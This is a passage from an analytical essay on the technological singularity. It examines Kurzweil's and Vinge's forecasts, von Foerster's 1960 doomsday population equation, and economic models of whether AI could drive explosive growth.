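In his best-known forecasts, Kurzweil predicts that an AI will be able to do everything a human can do by 2029. By 2045, as *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him, people will "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with the intelligence they have created. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he has bet the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that an AI will be able to pass as human by 2029. Kurzweil kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

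Kurzweil estimated that a human brain performs 20 quadrillion calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's 1998 figure. In his 2001 essay, he expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of one brain around 2023 and of ten billion brains around 2049. Like Moravec, he observed that even very large errors in the brain estimate would shift these dates by only a few years. He also agreed that hardware was not enough, and expected researchers to find the software by scanning the brain and copying its methods.

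None of these dates marks a point where a curve becomes infinite. In the 2001 essay Kurzweil wrote that growth rates would "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large". He was firmer in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), where he called discussions of infinity irrelevant. He compared the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, where density is finite. His view is close to Vinge's, but Kurzweil thinks people can still say a good deal about what lies beyond the horizon.

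### The plot of milestones

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil supported the general law with a chart of milestones running from the origin of life to the computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step along an axis multiplies the number of years by ten. The points fall close to a straight line, with the time between events shrinking towards the present.

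Such a line can appear without any acceleration. Suppose an equally important event has happened every ten years for the past 10,000 years. A historian who knows recent times best lists only the events of 8,000, 4,000, 2,000, 1,000, 500 and 250 years ago.

| Years ago | Years to the next event on the list | Equally important events left out between them |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 4,000 | 399 |
| 4,000 | 2,000 | 199 |
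| 2,000 | 1,000 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 49 |
| 500 | 250 | 24 |

The first two columns both halve from row to row, so the points form a straight line on logarithmic scales. This pattern looks like acceleration, but it reflects how selective the historian's list is at each distance from the present.

Real lists are less regular. If one milestone happened T years ago, and the next happened anywhere between two-thirds of T and a tenth of T years ago, the gap between them is between a third and nine-tenths of T. But differences of this size hardly show on a chart that runs from billions of years down to a few decades.

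In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), the political blogger Kevin Drum extended Kurzweil's line to the present and found that it put the singularity at "now". The technology writer Kevin Kelly took up Drum's finding in an essay for The Technium, his online book in progress, and argued that any graph of this type will do the same. In a version of the essay in Veneer Magazine, he added that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the chart in the 1700s and found the singularity happening then.

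Kelly slightly overstates his case. If the imaginary historian had listed all thousand events, every gap would have been ten years and the line would have been flat. A list that applied one standard of importance to every period could therefore show real acceleration. Nobody has such a list for the whole history of life, because evidence of older events is much sparser.

Kurzweil called Drum's extension "utterly invalid", because a logarithmic scale of years before the present cannot run into the future. In his view, the chart shows only that change has accelerated in the past. That is a fair answer to Drum, and it means nobody can derive the date 2045 from the chart. But the answer doesn't address selection, which casts doubt even on the past acceleration.

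Another weakness of the data is that the fifteen lists of milestones, which Kurzweil presented as independent sources, were not all independent. The physicist Theodore Modis had collected fourteen of them for his own articles, and described their quality in *The Singularity Myth* (2006), a review of Kurzweil's book. One list had come to him without dates, so he had supplied them himself. Another consisted of his own guesses. The other twelve lists had strongly influenced both the dates and the guesses. The fifteenth list was Modis's average of thirteen of the others. Only Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar" had come to him with dates for the whole period from the Big Bang to the internet.

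### Exponentials and S-curves

Modis's broader objection is that natural growth follows S-curves, which look exponential only in their early stages. He uses the logistic curve

X(t) = M/(1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

where M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and α the steepness. Long before the midpoint this is almost exactly an exponential. By the time X reaches 13 percent of M, the matching exponential is about 15 percent too high, which Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, takes as the point where people can tell the two apart. At that stage, X has less than eight times its present size left to reach.

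Kurzweil grants that his exponentials will eventually level off, but in the 2001 essay he wrote that the limits of matter and energy would not become an issue in the twenty-first century. Until those limits were reached, he argued, new technologies would replace exhausted ones. Modis replies that a chain of S-curves forms a larger S-curve with its own ceiling.

Modis has difficulty finding that ceiling in advance. He fits twentieth-century data on world population with an S-curve that levels off at about 9 billion. In the same chapter, he fits data since the time of Christ with an S-curve that levels off at 1.75 trillion around the year 2700. Both curves fit their data well, but their ceilings differ by a factor of almost 200. Modis admits that the second ceiling is very uncertain, and the ceiling for any technology still in its early growth is uncertain for the same reason. He makes a good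 case that exponential growth must end, but gives much weaker support for the claim that this will happen before 2045.

Modis made forecasts that people could check. He calculated that an exponential trend would bring new milestones, comparable with those already on the lists, in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and more of them in 2025 alone than in the entire twentieth century. In an update twenty years after his 2002 article, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he found that none of the first three had appeared. His S-curve puts the next milestone around 2033, perhaps as a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. Modis was judging his own forecasts, and someone else might already count recent advances in AI as a milestone. Still, it would be hard to argue that 2025 brought more great changes than the twentieth century. This is good evidence against an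 exponential trend in milestones, but it doesn't bear on Kurzweil's computing forecasts.

### The hardware record

Those forecasts are easier to check. Katja Grace (2015), a researcher at AI Impacts, compared computing prices with Moravec's extrapolation. His graph implied a price of about $1 for a billion floating-point operations a second, and she estimated $3. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every year, a factor of three is less than two years of progress, so Moravec's curve had held up well.

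Kurzweil's forecast had done worse. His formula gives about 32 trillion calculations a second for $1,000 in 2015, while at Grace's price the same money would buy about 330 billion floating-point operations a second, roughly a hundredth as many. But Kurzweil had assumed that machines after 2000 would do mainly neural-network calculations, which he expected to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones, so whether his forecast failed depends partly on what counts as a calculation.

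Figures for the total supply of computing power are not enough to test Kurzweil's formula, because the total also rises when buyers spend more. For 2026, the formula gives growth in computing per dollar of about 2.2-fold a year. If the chips sold in a year had 2.5 times the combined computing power of those sold the year before, but spending on them had grown by half, computing per dollar would have risen only about 1.7-fold. At that rate it would double about every 16 months, instead of every 10 or 11 as the formula implies.

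## The singularity as a limit of prediction: von Neumann, Lem and Vinge

The word "singularity" entered the subject through a remark about a point beyond which life as we know it could not continue. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recorded the remark in an obituary of his friend John von Neumann, who had helped create game theory and the electronic computer and died in February 1957.

### Ulam's sentence and von Neumann's essay

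Ulam's *John von Neumann* (1958) mentions the singularity in one sentence. Ulam recalls a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in the way people live, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which familiar human affairs could not continue. Ulam is paraphrasing, gives no date, and does not make clear which of them chose the word "singularity". He does not mention machine intelligence. Just before this, he reports von Neumann's fear that people might stop valuing abstract science, because "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future". The conversation may therefore have been about human interests as much as machinery.

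In mathematics, an essential singularity is stranger than a point where a function goes to infinity. The hyperbola 1/(1 − t) has a pole at t = 1, so its size grows without limit as t approaches 1 from any direction. The function e^(1/x) has an essential singularity at x = 0. It grows without limit as x approaches zero through positive numbers, but falls to zero as x approaches through negative ones. If x can be complex, the function takes every value except zero infinitely often, however close x stays to zero. Ulam doesn't say whether anyone meant the phrase so exactly, but the exact meaning suits a failure of prediction better than runaway growth. He also wrote that von Neumann's knowledge of history led him to forecast by "a sort of analytic continuation". This is a way of extending a function beyond the region where its values are known, and singularities can block it.

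Von Neumann gave his own view of the future in *Can We Survive Technology?*, an essay in the June 1955 issue of *Fortune*. He argued that faster machinery had mostly let people act over larger areas and had done less to save time, because human reactions and habits set most time scales. Expansion into new territory had absorbed the strains that technology caused, but by 1955 the effects of technology extended over roughly the whole Earth, leaving little room to expand. He expected the resulting crisis to grow far beyond earlier ones by 1980. "For progress there is no cure," he wrote, and he thought banning dangerous technologies would not solve the problem because useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate.

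Von Neumann added that technical change transforms politics and society in ways that "are not a priori predictable", and that most first guesses about the results are wrong. He himself thought that energy might be free within a few decades, and that people would probably be altering the climate deliberately on a scale hard to imagine in 1955, but neither has happened. He discussed automation as a means of running factories and planning supplies, but did not consider machines that think. If the conversation in the obituary ran along the same lines, the limit he saw on prediction came from the pace and reach of technology controlled by people.

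### Lem's machines

The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem expected people to build minds they could not understand. In 1964 he published *Summa Technologiae*, a long essay on the future of technology. Nautilus' *The Book No One Read* compares it to Thomas Aquinas's *Summa Theologica*, with science in place of scripture. One chapter is about "intelectronics", Lem's word for artificial intelligence, and includes sections on an "intelligence amplifier" and on the "black box", a device that people can use without knowing how it works.

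According to *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, Lem believed that machine intelligence would evolve, because design could produce only philosophies, while evolution could produce philosophers. He also thought the result might be profoundly alien. Such machines would be hard to understand even if they were no cleverer than people. An engineer who designs a part knows what it is for, but someone who breeds machines and keeps the best ones knows only that they passed the tests. Their behaviour could still be easy to predict, just as most cat owners know how their cat will react to the sound of a tin opening, though nobody can read its intentions from its neurons.

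Lem later imagined a machine that was both alien and superior in *Golem XIV*, published as a book in 1981 with a mock title page from Indiana University Press dated 2047. The American military builds Golem, a computer, to help it fight wars, but Golem grows far more intelligent than people and loses interest in the work. According to Wikipedia's article on the book, it pauses its own development for a while so that it can still communicate with humans. It lectures them about humanity and itself, then leaves the human world without explanation.

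A novelist can give a superhuman character only thoughts that the novelist has had first, and this limits Golem's lectures. On Lem.pl's *Golem XIV* page, Lem admits that many of Golem's views on the accidental creation of man are his own, expressed with more emphasis and pathos.

### The story nobody could write

Vernor Vinge met this difficulty as a young writer. After "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), his story about a chimpanzee whose brain is linked directly to a computer, he proposed a sequel about a human with superhuman intelligence. John W. Campbell, who had written about self-improving machines in the 1930s and was now a magazine editor, rejected it, saying that nobody could write such a story. Classics of Science Fiction's *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction?* (2025) calls this silly, because Campbell had published stories about space travel decades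 before NASA existed. The comparison is imperfect, because writers could understand what a trip to the Moon would involve without having left the Earth, but they can't write down a thought they are unable to have.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours that runs much faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind that is better in some deeper way. A novelist can imitate the weak kind by spending a month on what the character works out in a second, but more time is little help with the strong kind. Vinge asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at high speed, would produce any human insight.

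Vinge first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, and put the idea into print in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. In the passage quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a turning point that they can no more see past than into the middle of a black hole. He said that this already haunted science-fiction writers, and that a writer who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

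Vinge's own novels use other devices. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), people come out of suspended animation to find that the rest of humanity has vanished, and they can only guess why. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), the laws of nature differ from one part of the galaxy to another. In the region that includes Earth, technical progress levels off after a few hundred years, so superhuman minds never arise there.

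In a 2001 interview that the dictionary also quotes, Vinge said that he and von Neumann both expected a situation that people could not know in advance. In his account, von Neumann expected it to come from very advanced technology in general, while for Vinge the fundamental reason was that technology would create something smarter than humans.

### The 1993 paper and its forecast

Vinge gave the idea its fullest statement in the 1993 paper, where he named four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise:

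1. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
2. Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a single superhuman entity.
3. The links between people and computers might become so close that the users would count as superhumanly intelligent.
4. Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence would probably be much easier than building a superhuman AI from scratch, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He had also hoped it would be safer, but came to doubt this because humans evolved through a long history of deadly competition. He thought a mind built from scratch might be more benign.

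Like von Neumann, Vinge did not think people could stop the process by agreement. He argued that every advance in automation gives its owner an economic or military advantage, so a ban would only ensure that someone else got it first. He took from I. J. Good the idea that smarter machines would design still smarter ones.

Vinge wrote in the abstract that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist "within thirty years". In the text he gave dates, because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He based the forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants had agreed with Hans Moravec that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032,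 a range only slightly wider than Vinge's.

As of December 2026, Vinge's forecast has neither come true nor failed. The thirty years given in his abstract ended in March 2023, but the range in the text has four years left. Machines now outdo people at many kinds of intellectual work, and Sam Altman has already declared that the singularity has arrived. But Vinge expected the human era to end shortly after superhuman intelligence appeared, and people still run the companies and governments that build and use the machines.

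Vinge also described signs to look for. If the brain's neurons turned out to be far more powerful than most researchers thought, he expected hardware progress to begin levelling off in the early 2000s, with no singularity to follow. Instead, computing kept getting cheaper. In 1998 he added that programmers' methods would be a powerful clue. If they went on treating large systems as deterministic engineering, he would bet on failure. If they turned to biological methods, he thought animal terms might best describe the most powerful systems within ten or fifteen years. Neural networks, which engineers train on examples rather than program rule by rule, began to take over image recognition around 2012. This supports Vinge's view, and that of Lem, who had expected something similar in 1964. It is weaker evidence about the date, because a correct guess about the method does not show how far the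 method will go by 2030.

### The argument for unpredictability

Vinge stated the claim about prediction most strongly in a 1995 interview with *Wired*, which Elon University keeps in its collection of early predictions about the internet. He said that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". His case can be put as an argument with three premises:

1. Nobody can predict what an agent will do without being at least as intelligent as the agent.
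2. Once superhuman agents exist, their actions will direct the course of history.
3. Predicting history requires predicting the actions that direct it.

It follows that humans cannot predict history once superhuman agents exist.

Chess is a good test of the first premise. A weak player who could always predict a champion's next move could make that move and so play as well as the champion. Anyone who is worse at chess must therefore sometimes fail to predict the champion's moves. Someone who guesses right half the time has about one chance in a trillion of guessing forty moves in a row. The exception is that a weak player can predict a chess program's moves by running a copy of it, but this relies on the program's ability rather than the player's own.

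The same weak player can predict the result very well. Under the Elo system, which chess organizations use to rate players, a player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of

1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. With a lead of 800 points, this comes to 0.99. The champion will almost certainly win, though nobody in the audience can say how. This is a counterexample to the third premise. Superior intelligence makes the moves harder to foresee and the outcome easier, because the stronger player has more ways round every obstacle.

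The prediction depends on facts about chess that may not carry over to history. Spectators know that the champion wants to win. If the champion had secretly decided to lose, or to arrange the pieces in a pretty pattern, spectators could infer much less from the rating gap. The prediction also requires a weaker opponent. When two champions with equal ratings meet, the expected score is one half, and spectators can foresee neither the moves nor the winner. If several superhuman agents had conflicting aims, people might likewise be unable to foresee the agents' actions or which of them would prevail, even if everyone knew what each agent wanted.

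### Physics, resources and goals

Even an agent with unknown aims has to obey the laws of physics. A machine switched on today cannot affect anything more than a hundred light-years away within the next century, however clever it becomes. It will need energy and materials for almost any large project, so people can reasonably expect it to seek them. Defenders of the strong claim usually grant the point about physics. In a message quoted in the economist Robin Hanson's *Re: The Singularity* (1998), a correspondent named Dan C. held that nobody could assign a probability to any physically possible action of a superintelligence. Hanson replied that Dan C. probably could not think of a way to calculate the temperature of a black hole either, but other people could.

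Vinge answered arguments from physical limits by suggesting that some apparently fixed barriers may be human misconceptions. That is possible, but it is a poor reason to expect any particular barrier to fall. Defenders of unpredictability can argue more convincingly that the limits leave too many different futures possible. A future in which people flourish and a future without any people could both obey every law of physics and use the same amount of sunlight. Most of what people want to know about the future depends on what the superhuman agents are trying to do.

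How much people can foresee therefore depends heavily on whether they know the machine's goals. If the builders of a superhuman machine knew its goals, and it had no serious rivals, they could forecast the broad result without knowing its methods. If they did not know its goals, they could predict only that it would probably achieve them. The argument establishes that people could not foresee a superhuman agent's methods in full. To justify "completely unknowable", it would also have to show that nobody can know the agent's goals, which is not among its three premises.

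Vinge did not treat the future as completely unknowable either. In his 1993 paper, he predicted faster progress and minds that could share thoughts at great speed and merge or copy parts of themselves. In 1998 Hanson asked 34 people to comment on the idea, and thirteen did, as he reports in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. In his reply, Vinge noted that the commenters most often criticized the claim of unknowability, whereas in earlier conversations people had mostly doubted that machines could match humans at all. He was still drawn to the strong claim but admitted that he had no decisive argument for it. He mainly defended a milder one, that progress after superhuman intelligence would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress. He even suggested that the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's, with an extraordinarily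 good intuition beneath it.

The milder claim is much easier to accept. People already forecast history badly, as von Neumann's guesses about free energy show, even though they can rely on people in the near future wanting roughly what people want now. Superhuman agents might want different things, which would make forecasting even harder.

Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, disputed the timing more than the milder claim that the future could become very hard to imagine. Most thoughtful people, he wrote, would grant that this might be true of our descendants after a billion more years of technical progress, but Vinge was suggesting that a comparable change could happen within a few years of the first superhuman machines. Vinge supported this with an analogy. Natural selection tests an idea by letting animals live or die, humans can test one in their heads thousands of times faster, and machines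 will run such simulations faster still. Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up as the processors behind it get faster. He objected that progress accelerated greatly over the past hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers became enormously faster over the past century without much increase in the rate of progress.

The first fact shows only that other things can speed progress up. The second is harder for Vinge to explain, though he could answer that in 1998 people were still doing nearly all the thinking, with computers as their tools. His analogy is a reason to expect faster progress once machines do the thinking, but it does not show how fast that progress would be, and the limit on prediction depends on its speed. If superhuman minds took centuries to transform the world, people could watch the early changes and revise their forecasts,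 and might predict the next ten years about as well as they do now.

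## Growth that reaches infinity at a date: population and economic models

The "essential singularity" in Ulam's obituary of von Neumann may have been a figure of speech. Two years later, in November 1960, *Science* published a paper with an equation in which the world's population becomes infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The lead author, Heinz von Foerster, was an Austrian-born physicist at the University of Illinois and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. He wrote it with two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot.

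### The doomsday equation

Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so each extra fly lowers the percentage growth rate, and the population levels off. In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot suggested that people differ from flies because they communicate. They can form coalitions, until humanity is like a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition plays better, so the percentage growth rate should rise with population.

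To test the idea, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s. The curve that fitted best was

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The typical gap between the curve and the estimates was about 7 percent. In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, this curve corresponds to a growth exponent p of 2.01, well above the value of 1 that separates exponential from hyperbolic growth. Each doubling takes about half the time left before the infinity. In 1960 that meant a doubling in roughly thirty years. By 2016, as Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, works out, it meant five years, and by the end of 2025 six months.

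The decimal .87 puts the infinity in mid-November, within a couple of days. Von Foerster's birthday was 13 November, which fell on a Friday in 2026. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen said that the date was a joke and pointed out that von Foerster's paper gives an error of plus or minus five and a half years. That range runs from spring 2021 to spring 2032.

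Another of the paper's jokes is that the formula, run backwards, puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, which is much longer than any estimate of the age of the universe. But the authors were serious about the need to control population. They expected technology to keep feeding everyone, so that their great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would "be squeezed to death". To prevent this, they proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold population steady as a thermostat does temperature. It would have to cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, or a little over two children per family.

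### How the fit failed

At the start of 1990, 36.87 years remained. Raising 36.87 to the power 0.99 gives 35.56, and dividing 179 billion by 35.56, as the formula requires, gives 5.03 billion people. The economist Michael Kremer, in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), lists an actual population of 5.33 billion. The table repeats this comparison for other years, taking actual populations from Kremer up to 1990 and, for 2026, the figure of around 8.3 billion from *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026).

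| Start of year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Error of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | 8 percent too low |
| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.69 | 11 percent too low |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 | 11 percent too low |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 | 6 percent too low |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 | 25 times too high |

The historian Alan MacEachern, in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), dates the failure to around 1993, when population began to fall behind the forecast. That is right for the totals, but the growth rates had diverged much earlier. Under the formula, annual population growth should have risen from 1.6 percent in the 1960s to 1.9 percent in the 1970s and 2.4 percent in the 1980s. In Kremer's figures, it fell from 2.0 to 1.9 to 1.8 percent. The forecast for 1990 was closer than the one for 1980 only because the formula had started too low and was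 catching up with the real population before it overtook it.

Cohen's explanation is that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. Without a peoplo-stat, the global birth rate has fallen to slightly less than half its 1960 level, roughly the cut the paper called for.

Several writers reassessed the paper as the date approached. The economist Javier Birchenall did so in *Science* itself, in "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark". In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) writes that Birchenall credits the paper with an innovation in modelling and covers both its early successes and its final failure, but misses that the paper was tongue-in-cheek. Rocha, who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, says its purpose was to show that a stationary model of a self-regulating system is hopeless, and to urge people to act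 on population growth before the planet's limits curbed it.

The paper's text mostly supports Rocha. Its subtitle predicts an infinite population only if growth continues as it had for the previous two thousand years, and its closing pages discuss how to prevent this. Von Foerster's own papers suggest how carefully the tone was chosen. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, found that the authors had first planned to say that humanity would "choke" to death. He also found that von Foerster, who had trained as a magician, wrote a withering rebuttal to one letter about the article before the editors told him the letter was a joke.

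The formula still fails as a forecast. A conditional forecast is useful only if its condition has some chance of holding, and apart from the remark about coalitions, the paper gave little reason to think that a larger population would keep growing faster. Economists later offered a better reason.

### More people, more ideas

Inventing an idea takes the same effort however many people use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, a larger population produces more ideas, and everyone can use them. In a poor farming society, better techniques support a larger population, which produces still more ideas. Kremer built a short model of this feedback loop.

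Let N be population, A the level of technology and Y total output, with the amount of land fixed:

Y = AN^α

Here α is less than 1, because each extra worker on the same land adds less output than the one before. Output per person is AN^(α − 1). Following Thomas Malthus, Kremer assumes that population rises when output per person is above some subsistence level and falls when it is below. Population therefore settles where AN^(α − 1) equals that level, which makes N proportional to A^(1/(1 − α)). In percentage terms, population then grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. If α is two-thirds, a 1 percent improvement in technology supports 3 percent more people.

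The second assumption is that technology's percentage growth rate is proportional to the number of potential inventors, so it equals gN, where g measures how inventive each person is. Putting the two together gives

dN/dt = (g/(1 − α)) × N²

This is hyperbolic growth with p = 2, almost exactly the exponent that von Foerster and his students had found in the data.

The match is partly luck, since Kremer chose his equation for ideas because it was simple. He also considered a version, suggested by the economist Charles Jones, in which existing technology helps inventors less. In an extreme case, each invention adds a fixed amount to A instead of a fixed percentage. The exponent then drops to about 1.67, or to about 1.9 if the model also includes capital and only a tenth of income goes to land. Both are above 1, so population still becomes infinite at a definite date. Under the Malthusian assumption,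 the model avoids infinity only if ideas get harder to find very quickly.

Kremer also used a test that does not depend on fitting a curve. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster, and in general they did. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology and the densest population, with the Americas next, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. This is good evidence, but it covers only five regions, and they differed in much besides population. The Old World, for example, had most of the large animals that people could domesticate.

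The model's weak point is its Malthusian assumption, which stopped being true. Kremer deals with this by letting population adjust to income slowly. As technological progress speeds up, output grows faster than population can, people become richer, and beyond some level of income they have fewer children. In this version, technological progress accelerates population growth for most of history but then slows it, well before anything becomes infinite. Actual population growth did slow after the 1960s.

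Technology could have kept accelerating after population growth slowed, but more output no longer meant more inventors. The main issue in the economics of AI is whether anything else could turn more output into more invention, as raising more children once did.

### Smooth acceleration or separate modes

A hyperbola describes the whole of history as one process. Robin Hanson thought that history looked more like a few long periods of steady growth, with jumps between them. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) used estimates of total world output going back two million years. The best-fitting hyperbola reached infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10 percent, compared with 1.7 percent for a combination of three exponentials.

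| Growth mode | Time for output to double | Starts to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

Each mode is more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. Hanson calculated that if another mode arrived with a similar speed-up, the economy would double about every two weeks. He called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate", and in the abstract of a later version he wrote that history "weakly suggests" such a mode within the next century. Growth within each mode is exponential, so only an endless series of ever-faster modes would produce a finite-time singularity. Hanson thought such a series unreasonable to expect.

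The better fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because the three exponentials have eight adjustable parameters, compared with three for a simple hyperbola. The forecast also extrapolates from two transitions, or three if one counts the earlier growth of animal brains, as Hanson did. His method for dating the next mode gave 1976 and 1996, both of which had passed when he revised the paper.

Recent growth has also been slower than the model implies. At the date when industry starts to dominate, the model's growth rate is the average of the farming and industrial rates, or about 5.5 percent a year, but the world economy has grown by about 3 percent in most recent years. This doesn't refute the idea of separate modes, since Hanson's alternative model, a simple sum of four exponentials, has a current doubling time of 15 years, or about 4.7 percent a year, though that is also too fast.

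David Roodman added chance to the hyperbolic model in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Von Foerster's model treats history as a fixed curve with the estimates scattered around it. Roodman instead let random events, such as a plague or a burst of invention, change the size of the economy and therefore how fast it grows afterwards. This allowed him to calculate a range of dates for output becoming infinite, rather than a single date. Fitted to world output since 10,000 BC, the model gave a median date of 2047.

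Roodman took the result as a sign that the world economy might be less stable than a century of steady growth suggests, not as a forecast of infinite output in 2047 or any other year. Recent growth has been slower than his model predicts, but he pointed out that earlier slowdowns had each ended in a burst of innovation. That is fair, but it makes the model hard to test, because any slowdown could be temporary and only a very long one would count against the model.

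### How much of the data is guesswork

These studies share many of their early numbers, so they are less independent than they appear. Kremer took most of his from a 1978 atlas of population by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and some of the earliest from a 1960 article by Edward Deevey. The economist Brad De Long built his estimates of world output on Kremer's populations, and Hanson used De Long's, replacing only the figures before 10,000 BC. Angus Maddison's estimates are the usual alternative, but What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) notes that they too draw heavily on McEvedy and Jones for all dates before 1500.

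Another problem with the output figures is that nobody recorded world output in the year 1000, so De Long estimated it from population by assuming a simple relation between the population growth rate and output per person. If a curve fits both population and output, the fit to output is therefore not independent evidence for the curve over most of history.

Small errors in estimates of early populations also cause large errors in growth rates. Kremer lists 170 million people in the year 1 and 265 million in 1000, which implies growth of 0.044 percent a year. If the first figure should have been 250 million, the growth rate would be 0.006 percent, less than a seventh as much. That change would hardly show on a chart that runs from thousands of people to billions, but it matters a great deal to anyone trying to tell a smooth acceleration from a jump.

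The data do support the weaker claim that growth has sped up. World population grew by about 2 percent a year in the 1960s, and no plausible error in the ancient figures would bring the first millennium's rate close to that. The blogger Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, finds it beyond dispute that the period since the Industrial Revolution has been much shorter than earlier ones and had much faster growth. He leaves open whether this came from continuous acceleration or from a new mode of growth. Growth could speed up again under either explanation, but only continuous acceleration gives a date at which it would reach infinity.

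Tom Davidson uses the same fact more cautiously in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a report for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. He argues that because growth has sped up a great deal over history, even someone who trusts no particular model should give some probability to its doing so again. Davidson counts growth of more than 30 percent a year as explosive. At that rate the economy would double in less than three years, which would be extraordinary but far from infinite growth.

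### Machines in place of children

The old loop broke because richer people did not have more children, but a richer economy can build more machines. If machines could do the work of people, more capital would produce more output, which would pay for more capital. Coefficient Giving's report finds that standard growth models that assume such machines typically predict explosive growth. As the old doomsday date approached, *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) observed that hyperbolic growth had returned as a hypothesis about software.

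One objection is that such results depend on assumptions that have to be exactly right. *The limits to explosive growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, explains the problem with a model in which output depends only on capital raised to a power. Output reaches infinity if that power, which acts as the growth exponent p, is even slightly above 1, and growth eventually slows if it is slightly below.

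This objection is strong against output reaching infinity but much weaker against fast growth. Suppose machines do all the work, a fixed share of output goes into building more of them, and the stock of machines is growing at 10 percent a year. By the time the stock is a thousand times as large, the growth rate will have fallen to about 7 percent with a power of 0.95, or risen to about 14 percent with a power of 1.05. Only the second economy ever reaches infinity, which takes it 200 years, but both become a thousand times as large within a century. Diminishing returns would have to be considerably stronger to keep growth near its usual rate.

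Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones raised a more serious difficulty in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In their model, production consists of many tasks that machines take over one by one, and the tasks are poor substitutes for one another. For example, a hospital with unlimited computing power would still need someone to turn the patients over. Growth may therefore depend more on the tasks that are essential and hard to improve than on those an economy does well.

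In the simplest case, every product needs equal amounts of 100 tasks, and people start out doing all of them. If machines take over 90 tasks at no cost, the workers can move to the other ten, and output rises to ten times its original level. If machines take over 99, it rises to a hundred times that level. Faster machines can't raise it further, because output is then limited by how fast people do the last task. Output can grow without limit only if machines can do all 100.

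The same reasoning can explain why two centuries of automation have brought steady growth. In the simple case, if machines take over 2 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, output grows by about 2 percent a year, however many tasks are already automated. In the paper's version, more of one task can partly make up for less of another, so the numbers differ, but steady automation still produces steady exponential growth. Farming fits the pattern well. Machines made farm workers far more productive, and in rich countries farming shrank to a small share of the economy instead of speeding up growth in the rest of it.

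Aghion and his colleagues left open the possibility of a singularity and distinguished two kinds of growth explosion. In the first, the growth rate keeps rising but output stays finite at every date. They found that this can happen if machines do every task in producing goods while technology keeps improving. In the second, output becomes infinite at a definite date. This can happen if machines also take over the production of ideas and existing ideas make new ones easier to find.

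Anyone who expects a transformation can accept much of the argument about bottlenecks. A hundredfold rise in output would change the world more than the Industrial Revolution has so far, and it would leave one task in a hundred for people. The bottleneck rules out infinite output before automation is complete. The timing of the hundredfold rise depends on how quickly machines take over tasks, which the model takes as given.

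### Nordhaus's tests

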